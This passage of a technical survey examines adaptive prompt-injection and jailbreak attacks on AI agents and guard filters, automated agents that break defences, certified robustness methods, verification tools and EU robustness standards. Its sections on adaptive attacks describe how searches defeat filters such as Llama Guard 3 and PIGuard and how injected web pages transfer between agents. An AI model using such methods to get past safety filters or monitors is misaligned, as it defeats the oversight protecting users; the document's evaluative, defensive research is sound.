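An adaptive attack may succeed more often than a fixed one because it adapts to the defence, because it is better at fooling any model, or because the evaluators tried it on easier cases. Results for an undefended model help separate these explanations, because it has no defence to adapt to.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences for agents. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, including Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. Both studies also tested undefended models. The table shows one large rise from each study.

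| Study and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Fixed attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Le and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 25.6% | 98.0% |

The first row gives the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Averaged over all seven defences, the rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. But He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save computing, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40. They picked those 40 because a fixed attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. Without a defence, the rate rose by about 11 points, so the average rise of 20 points can't all come from adapting to the defences.

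The choice of cases could in theory explain even PIGuard's much larger rise, but it is unlikely to. The best fixed attack succeeded against PIGuard on 24 of the 420 cases (5.7%). If all 24 were among the chosen 40, that attack would have succeeded on 60% of the 40, more than the best adaptive attack did. But if a third of the 420 cases were vulnerable, including all 24, then 40 vulnerable cases drawn at random would contain only about seven of the 24, and the fixed attack would succeed on about 17% of the 40. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show whether the choice of cases explains the rise.

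The adaptive attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The selection rule ensured that at least one fixed attack had beaten the undefended model on each of the 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5%. An attacker who tried the known attacks first would have done better. The weakness of the adaptive attacks also limits what He and colleagues can claim for their own defence, which trains an agent to check that its next action serves the user's request. The defence kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%. The average on Qwen3-4B was 2.9%, compared with 32.1% without a defence. That is a large improvement against these attacks, but a stronger search might find more failures.

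Le and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The fixed attacks were harmful requests disguised in advance, and the filter stopped about two thirds of those that would have worked on the undefended model, leaving a success rate of 8.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 97.9% of the time with the filter and 98.0% without it, so the filter gave almost no protection. The undefended results are needed to interpret the rise from 8.2% to 97.9%, because the adaptive attack was also much stronger overall.

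The same adaptive attack succeeded much less often on two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but the filter made little difference there too. It lowered the success rate from 30.3% to 29.3% on GLM-5.2 and from 19.4% to 16.6% on Kimi K3. An evaluator who tested Kimi K3 only with the filter might wrongly credit the filter with resistance that comes mostly from the model.

Web agents can be attacked through what they see on the screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with harmless-looking pop-ups on mock web pages. The attacks hide the malicious destination in the page's code and don't alter individual pixels. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. For each type of agent, the fixed and adaptive attacks started from the same 180 pages, so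 the choice of pages can't explain the difference between their results.

Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types of agent. But the fixed attacks already averaged 78% on agents that saw only screenshots and 81% on agents that also received the list, because most defences had almost no effect. The success rate rose most against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots for signs of an attack, going from 15.9% to 80.6% on agents that also received the list. The fixed attack's low success rate there was partly accidental, because plain borders around the screenshots had set off one of SnapGuard's checks.

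For several of these defences, the choice of fixed attack mattered more than adaptation. The defences had cut the attack success rate to nearly zero on older test pages that stated the malicious request openly. Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own fixed pages, which cut the success rate on those pages from about 90% to zero for both types of agent. But for agents that received the list, false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The result on the fixed pages also doesn't show how the detector would handle new adaptive attacks.

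Comparing defences requires an attack tuned to each one. *RATION* tuned its iterative attacks only to its own defence and warns that the results may understate the other defences' vulnerability. *APEX* (2026), which also proposes a defence for agents, tunes its attacks to each defence separately and runs the original and adaptive versions on the same cases.

### AI agents that break defences

Expert attackers are scarce, so adaptive testing would be much more common if software could do it. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, an AI agent receives the code of an image defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them, and must alter the images to fool the defence. The benchmark contains 51 defences from real research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy by more than half.

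This standard doesn't test whether the defence's original claim was true. A defence that drops from 90% to 50% under attack counts as unbroken even if its designers claimed it would keep 85%, and one whose designers correctly claimed 40% counts as broken. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack is not conclusive evidence against a published method, because they may have tested a simplified version or used poor settings.

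In the first version of the benchmark paper, from March 2025, the agent that did best on real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. In the version published at a conference later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises.

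Many of the failures came from software problems. The Claude 3.7 agent got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. An agent's failure on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

These scores are also weak evidence of what current agents can do, because the newest model in the benchmark's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), which measures related skills, agents modified existing attack programs, tested the results and built on the best ones without human help. Their programs beat more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some worked against MetaSecAlign even though the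 agents had developed them on unrelated models. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) used automated research to look for weaknesses in production agents. Its attacks succeeded on 47.0% of new cases with one attempt each, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier search method, and took fewer queries to develop. But the paper doesn't count how many published defences fail, so its results don't give a basis for revising the 37%.

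### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders can object that real attackers know less and have less money than these researchers. A defence that a specialist can beat may still be worth using if it makes most attacks unprofitable. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. The Android malware tests also support the objection, since a commercial obfuscation tool lowered detection far less than an attacker who knew the detector did.

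Suppose each independent attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, so a success costs c/p on average. If a defence lowers p from 50% to 5%, the average cost rises from 2c to 20c. This deters an attacker who would gain 10c from a success, but not one who would gain 100c.

The benefit is much smaller if attackers can reuse what works. If an attack costs $200 to find and works on 10,000 targets, the search costs two cents per target. Zhang and colleagues took web pages that had already fooled one agent and tried them, without further changes, on two others with the same defences. The pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average, depending on the agent. An attacker may therefore be able to find a working attack by testing on a different system, without alerting the defender.

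Some defences barely increase the number of queries an attack needs. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues first succeeded after a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with either Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude cases where the search failed, so they understate the effect of PIGuard, which also reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 71%. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

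Automation can also make expertise cheaper, so a cost estimate based on the wages of human experts could soon be out of date. In the March 2025 tests on AutoAdvExBench, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, although most of their attempts on real research code failed.

A claim that a defence is robust needs a certificate or, failing that, a strong adaptive search that finds no successful attack. One valid success refutes the claim for that input. A claim that a defence makes attacks harder isn't refuted by a single success, but it needs measurements of the time, money and attempts an attacker needs with and without the defence, using the most efficient attack available.

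It also needs evidence about what attackers gain, whether they share working attacks and how they respond when an attack stops working. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, and the 2026 comparisons used simulated attackers. A company could get better evidence by giving a defence to randomly chosen customers and comparing their losses with other customers' losses over several months, so that attackers have time to notice and adapt.

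## What can be proved about a many-feature decision

For some many-feature decisions, a certificate takes only simple counting.

### A vote among separate groups

Suppose a designer splits a filter's features into 101 separate groups, trains one classifier on each group and takes a vote. On one message, 80 classifiers vote "spam" and 21 vote "legitimate". Each feature belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one vote. An attacker who changes 29 features can flip at most 29 votes, which leaves spam ahead by at least 51 to 50. Flipping 30 votes could make it 50 to 51, so the certificate covers only 29 changed features. Each flipped vote narrows the gap by two, so the number of features covered is half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

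The proof holds for any type of individual classifier, including deep networks, and the attacker can change each of the 29 features by any amount. Each pixel is an input to only one classifier, whereas in an ordinary image network one pixel can affect many learned patterns at once.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, call this method feature partition aggregation. For CIFAR-10 they trained 115 small networks, each on its own set of about nine of the image's 1,024 pixels, spread evenly across the picture. With more groups, the attacker has more votes to change, but each classifier has less information, and every wrong vote cancels a right one.

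With more than two classes, some votes go to classes that cannot win. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a second round, in which every network votes for one of the two leading classes. This raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13, which means that on at least half of the test images, the system was correct and provably stayed correct under any change to 13 pixels.

The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input, but still influences only one vote.

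### Hiding most of the pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get a similar guarantee from a single network. Their method makes thousands of copies of an image, hides all but k randomly chosen pixels in each, and gives the class that the network picks most often. If an attacker changes ρ of the image's d pixels, most copies may show none of the changed pixels. The probability that a copy shows at least one is

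Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attack can change the share of copies assigned to any class by at most Δ. If the right class has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it therefore keeps its majority.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Levine and Feizi got their best results by keeping 45 of them in each copy. For an attack on eight pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the network has to be right on more than 88% of the copies. For 12 pixels, Δ is above 0.5, and this proof can't certify any image, even if the network is right on every copy. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the copies harder to recognise, and accuracy was 32% when five pixels were kept.

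The table compares the two methods. The improved version of ablation, by Jia and colleagues, uses a tighter proof.

| Data | Method | Median certificate | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary network | none | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Ablation, original | 8 pixels | 96.7% |
| MNIST | Ablation, improved | 10 pixels | 93.1% |
| MNIST | Separate groups | 10 pixels | 96.1% |
| MNIST | Separate groups | 12 pixels | 87.2% |
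| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | none | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, original | 7 pixels | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, improved | 10 pixels | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate groups | 10 pixels | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate groups | 13 pixels | 62.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against changes to about 1% of the pixels lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 18 points. On ImageNet, ablation had a median certificate of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network, though Levine and Feizi tested it on only 400 images. Ablation is also slow. Its improved version takes about five seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, while the vote among separate groups takes about seven milliseconds.

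Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier, using a search that uses only the classifier's outputs. The search needed to change a median of 31 pixels, so the true median is between the certified 8 and the attack's 31. The same search needed 9 pixels against an ordinary network and 4 against one trained to resist L∞ attacks, which is consistent with the conflict between resisting sparse attacks and resisting dense ones in the linear case.

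Conversely, these certificates guarantee nothing against an attacker who changes every pixel, even by only 1/255. Such a change affects all 115 groups, so the certificate must allow for all of their votes changing, even if the original vote was unanimous.

### Limiting what one region can do

A patch attack changes one region of an image in any way the attacker likes, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Because the changed pixels are next to each other, a defence can limit how much any one region influences the decision.

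PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image. Suppose the areas are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels across a 224 by 224 image. There are then 26 × 26 = 676 areas, and a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them, or about 5%. Before adding up the evidence for a class, PatchGuard can mask a region where that evidence is suspiciously strong, so that a few very large values can't decide the result.

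PatchCleanser, also by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. It classifies the image under each mask and outputs the answer if it is the same every time. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority answer and adds a second mask, trying every one in the set. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, it becomes the output. If none does, the output is the majority answer.

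The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks. Suppose it is, and an attacker adds a patch. The mask that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels, so the classifier is right under that mask, whatever second mask is added. If all the one-mask answers agree, they are therefore right. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes the second round. The output is right in every case. With 36 masks, checking the requirement means classifying 666 masked images, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

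Patch certificates can depend heavily on the shape of the patch. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared several defences on CIFAR-10, using a 5-by-5-pixel square and the eight rectangles that contain 24 pixels. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Defence | 5 × 5 square | Worst 24-pixel rectangle | Best 24-pixel rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 60.0% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 57.7% | 0% | 72.7% |
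| Separate groups | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Improved ablation | 36.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |

One form of derandomised smoothing classifies vertical strips of the image and takes a vote. Suppose an image 32 pixels wide gives 32 overlapping strips, each 4 pixels wide and wrapping round at the edge. A patch one pixel wide touches 4 strips, so a lead of 9 votes is enough for a certificate. A patch 24 pixels wide touches 27 strips and could overturn even a unanimous vote, so no certificate is possible. The vote among separate pixel groups does worse on most shapes, but its guarantee doesn't require the defender to guess the shape, and it also covers 24 pixels scattered across the image.

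### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, protects against changes of limited L2 length. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many such noisy copies, and gives the most common class. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change shorter than

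R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst network that could have produced these two probabilities, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance r toward that boundary lowers the first probability from Φ(2.33) to Φ(2.33 − r/σ) and raises the second by the same amount. The two become equal when r/σ is 2.33, which again gives r = 1.16. For any other network with the same probabilities, the change must be at least as large.

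Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates them from a sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius rises to about 2.01. The image and the network are the same in both cases, so a small certified radius may only mean that the sample was too small.

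At 95% confidence, up to one attempted certificate in 20 could overstate the radius, and lowering that error rate requires more samples or smaller radii. The guarantee also applies to the class that would win a vote over every possible noisy copy, which a working system has to estimate from another sample. As Levine and Feizi explain for their own method, this estimate has its own chance of error, and the system may decline to answer when the vote is close.

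L∞ changes are harder to certify this way. Shifting each of d pixel values by ε gives a change of L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers L∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the radius of 1.16 covers about 5/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it covers less than 1/255. Certifying 8/255 there with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, and no network could recognise the image. A better calculation with the same two probabilities can't help, because the worst linear classifier may have its boundary at right angles to this kind of change.

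### Limiting how fast the output can change

An L2 certificate can be computed without sampling. If a network's score can't change by more than K for each unit of change in the input, an input with score f(x) keeps its class under any change shorter than |f(x)|/K. This is the distance formula for linear classifiers, with K in place of the length of the weight vector. K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so it bounds the gradient, which the linear approximation of a deep network did not.

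Multiplying the layers' constants gives a value for K, but it may be far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, this gives a K of 1,024, even if no actual change is doubled by all ten. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid much of this overestimate by using layers that rotate or shift the data without stretching it. They scaled the design to between 1 and 2 billion parameters and report that it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

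Smoothing is still useful where accuracy on large images matters most. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a faster method but reports that the methods with higher certified accuracy than its own on ImageNet all use diffusion models, which are image generators that can remove noise.

### Bounds and exact proofs on two neurons

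Verification tools search for a proof that a network is robust as it is, without adding noise. Many of the networks they handle consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs.

Suppose a network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x).

Its score is f = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and its decision is correct as long as f is positive. There are three ways a verifier can try to prove that f is positive.

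1. Interval bounds track only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so f is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't prove robustness, because the calculation allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which can't happen.
2. Linear bounds keep track of x. On this range, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the two bounds are added, x cancels and leaves 1, so f is at least 0.5. This proves robustness.
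3. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and f = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and f = 1.5 + x, again at least 0.5. This also proves that 0.5 is the lowest score the attacker can reach.

The linear bounds are exact here, but in larger networks they leave some slack at every layer. The best tools calculate linear bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to decide, because 30 neurons that could each be on or off may produce about a billion cases.

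Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "a or b or c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can check many conditions with one such neuron for each, and further neurons can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can output success only if some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT when each condition has three parts.

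The result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved, within the time limit, all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 robustness claims in the VGG16 test. Some claims covered changes to a single pixel, and others covered changes to the whole image.

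A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. Another test used vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters and L∞ changes of up to 1/255. The test excluded images that a simple method could verify, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the remaining 200 claims in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, far more than any other tool. The test was badly suited to catching false proofs because its makers had also removed most images with fooling inputs. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score needs an independent check.

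Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner, though the count includes cases where a tool claimed a fooling input without supplying a valid one. The winner's error came on a test with hidden fooling inputs that standard attacks often miss. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

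Rounding is also a problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step. Inputs very close to a decision boundary can change class when the same network runs on different software, so a proof that is valid for the exact network may not hold for the program in use.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is 73.71% accurate under attack with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. For the same perturbation set, the best network Kaulen trained for the competition has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, about 38 points lower. That isn't the record, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the best certified results at this perturbation size to networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

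The competition data show that Kaulen's network is not much more robust than the tools can prove. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and recorded how often it ran out of time. If its other answers are correct, the true robust accuracy can exceed the certified accuracy by at most the share of images it left undecided.

| L∞ limit | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
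|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 8/255, the tool determined whether the network was robust on nearly every image, so the low certified accuracy is almost entirely due to the network, not the tool. The network was trained to have narrow interval bounds, which makes proofs easier but limits what it can learn. It classifies only 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader. The 38-point gap therefore comes mostly from comparing two different networks, and it doesn't measure how much the leader's score would fall under a perfect attack.

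At 2/255, the difficulty of proof is a bigger limitation. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but it might be more robust, because the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. A developer who chose by certified accuracy alone could pick the less robust network.

A fair comparison requires all the figures to come from the same network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this, reporting ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its models. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* tries to narrow the gap by training certifiable networks to imitate networks that resist attacks well.

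### What a certificate leaves open

The vote of 80 to 21 is safe against changes to any 29 features, but not necessarily 30. The next message might split the classifiers 55 to 46, which would guarantee the result against only four changed features. Like any other test score, certified accuracy may not carry over to inputs from a different source.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. Suppose no word in the toy filter counts for more than one point, and a spammer changes eight words to lower a message's score from 7 to −1. Anything above 3 is spam, so the filter lets the message through. Changing three more words could raise the score to at most 2, so a certifier given only the altered message can correctly prove that no three-word change alters this mistaken decision. An operator who accepts only certified decisions still needs some reason to believe that attackers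 can't make changes outside the perturbation set.

A count of changed features is misleading when features change together, as they did when the Android malware attacks borrowed components from harmless apps. If one component adds 50 features in 50 different groups, it could change 50 votes. A designer who knows that these features arrive together can put them all in one group, so that the component can change only one vote. This works best if the features fall into natural bundles, as they do when each sensor supplies its own. In apps, the same feature may arrive alongside different ones each time, so the bundles overlap. Hammoudeh and Lowd extend their method to classifiers that share features, but finding the best possible guarantee is then NP-hard in general.

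### Why text is harder

Researchers can agree to study L∞ changes of up to 8/255 in images, even if real attackers ignore that limit. Text has no comparable convention. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words therefore allows some edits that should change the answer and excludes many paraphrases that should leave it the same. A list of approved synonyms avoids some bad edits, but a synonym that fits one sentence may be wrong in another.

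The competition's language test, safeNLP, is built from sentences that ask whether a chatbot is human or ask for medical advice. Its makers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning, and a language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The perturbation set for a sentence is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all its variants. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

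The winning tool settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 claims and refuting 662. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A fooling point inside the box may match no real sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may be harmless. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces its inputs. Ladner and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on common benchmarks for verifying language systems.

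Work on language models from 2025 and 2026 certifies narrower claims. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), adapts smoothing to attacks that replace words with synonyms. It classifies many altered copies of a prompt and filters out those whose meaning has changed, which allows larger certificates than earlier methods based on deleting words. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that answers are stable under random changes that keep a prompt's meaning, but it doesn't consider an attacker who picks the worst change.

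*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with tampering in the training data. It divides the data among several models, so one poisoned document reaches only one of them, and combines their outputs, as in the vote among feature groups. Generated text is harder to certify than a classification because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the fifth token holds only if an attacker hasn't changed any of the first four. Single tokens are also the wrong unit to certify. Replacing "You" with "To" at the start of an answer may do no harm, but changing 2.2 g to 2.3 g, a quantity that probably takes about four tokens to write, could matter a great deal.

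The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, for models that read both images and text, certificates mostly apply to single components such as the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. Current guarantees largely do not cover how the model then combines image and text, writes its answer or follows instructions.

None of these certificates covers the jailbreaks and prompt injections that defeated all twelve defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, because the attackers could write any text. A proof against such attacks would need an exact definition of a forbidden output and a perturbation set that includes arbitrary text. Agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text come closer to such a guarantee. If an agent completes its plan before opening an email, nothing in the email can change the plan, but the email can still supply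 false information for the plan to use.

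## What laws and standards accept as evidence of robustness

Few systems on the market come with a mathematical certificate, which is a proof about a classifier's decision, yet someone has to decide whether companies may sell them or airlines may fly with them. People call that decision certification too, but the certificate in this case records an assessor's judgement that the evidence about a system meets a written requirement. The evidence can include proofs, but most of it is usually test reports, design documents and records of how the developer worked.

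A system can have a mathematical proof of robustness or an assessor's certificate without having the other. A network that finds runways in camera images might have a proof covering every brightness change of up to 1/255, and an assessor could still reject it because nobody had tested it in low sun. An assessor might approve a program that ranks job applications without any proof of its robustness.

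### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it calls high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts, but not ordinary spam filters.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. The paragraph on robustness requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The paragraph on cybersecurity requires it to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The developer's measures must address, "where appropriate", inputs designed to make the model err. So the Act mostly treats what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the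 EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the legal terms with those of machine learning and identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Suppose applicants learn to hide keywords in white text on their CVs. The article doesn't specify how many hidden words the developer of the screening software must allow for, whether to assume that applicants know the model's weights, or what share of doctored CVs may get through. Lawyers could also dispute whether an applicant, who is entitled to submit a CV, counts as an unauthorised third party under the article.

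Other articles fill some of these gaps. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the developer chooses them to suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it lets developers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including recruitment.

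None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the supporting standards are ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers those that public authorities use. A company could therefore keep selling an older screening model that it never tested against adaptive attacks.

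### The supporting European standards

Developers will look to harmonised standards for the detail that Article 15 leaves out. A system that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. Under these measures, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

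By October 2026, the EU AI Act had only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It therefore gives none with Article 15, which covers robustness.

The robustness standard is at an early stage. The original plan covered accuracy and robustness in one document, but *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a separate part on robustness. That part has a start date of 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

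The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) went out for comment in May, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of January 2027. The draft has clauses on four things an evaluation needs: choosing relevant attacks, what testers should assume the attacker knows, when to test during a system's life, and acceptance criteria. The clause on attacker knowledge doesn't by itself make a test adaptive, because testers who assume the attacker has full knowledge can still run an attack written for another model.

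The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way, but it doesn't say how to measure the perturbation or how large it can be. Read strictly, this definition excludes the Android malware that evaded detection by adding whole components from harmless apps, because those changes were large. The draft also covers "model evasion", which it defines without a size limit, so a careful tester would include such attacks. But a tester in a hurry could run only projected gradient descent on a few images.

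Under the draft, developers who can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another if they justify it in writing. This flexibility makes sense because, for example, no verifier can handle a large language model. It also means two products could meet the same standard with very different evidence. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

### International guidance on methods

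The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029, begun in 2021, addresses the robustness of neural networks. It sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three families.

Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of inputs and calculate how far the result might be from the true value. Formal methods, such as the verification tools in the previous section, search for a proof that a property holds for every input in a set. Empirical methods include field trials and benchmark comparisons, and rely more on expert judgement to interpret the results.

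Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 gives background on existing methods, and Europe adopted it as CEN and CENELEC's technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

The ISO/IEC 24029 series helps a developer carry out an assessment properly, but the developer still has to decide what to assess. A statistical test with random noise and a formal proof for changes of up to 1/255 can both follow good practice, yet neither provides much evidence of robustness against an attacker who uses a sticker. An assessor who reads that a company "applied ISO/IEC 24029" needs to ask which property the company tested and over which inputs.

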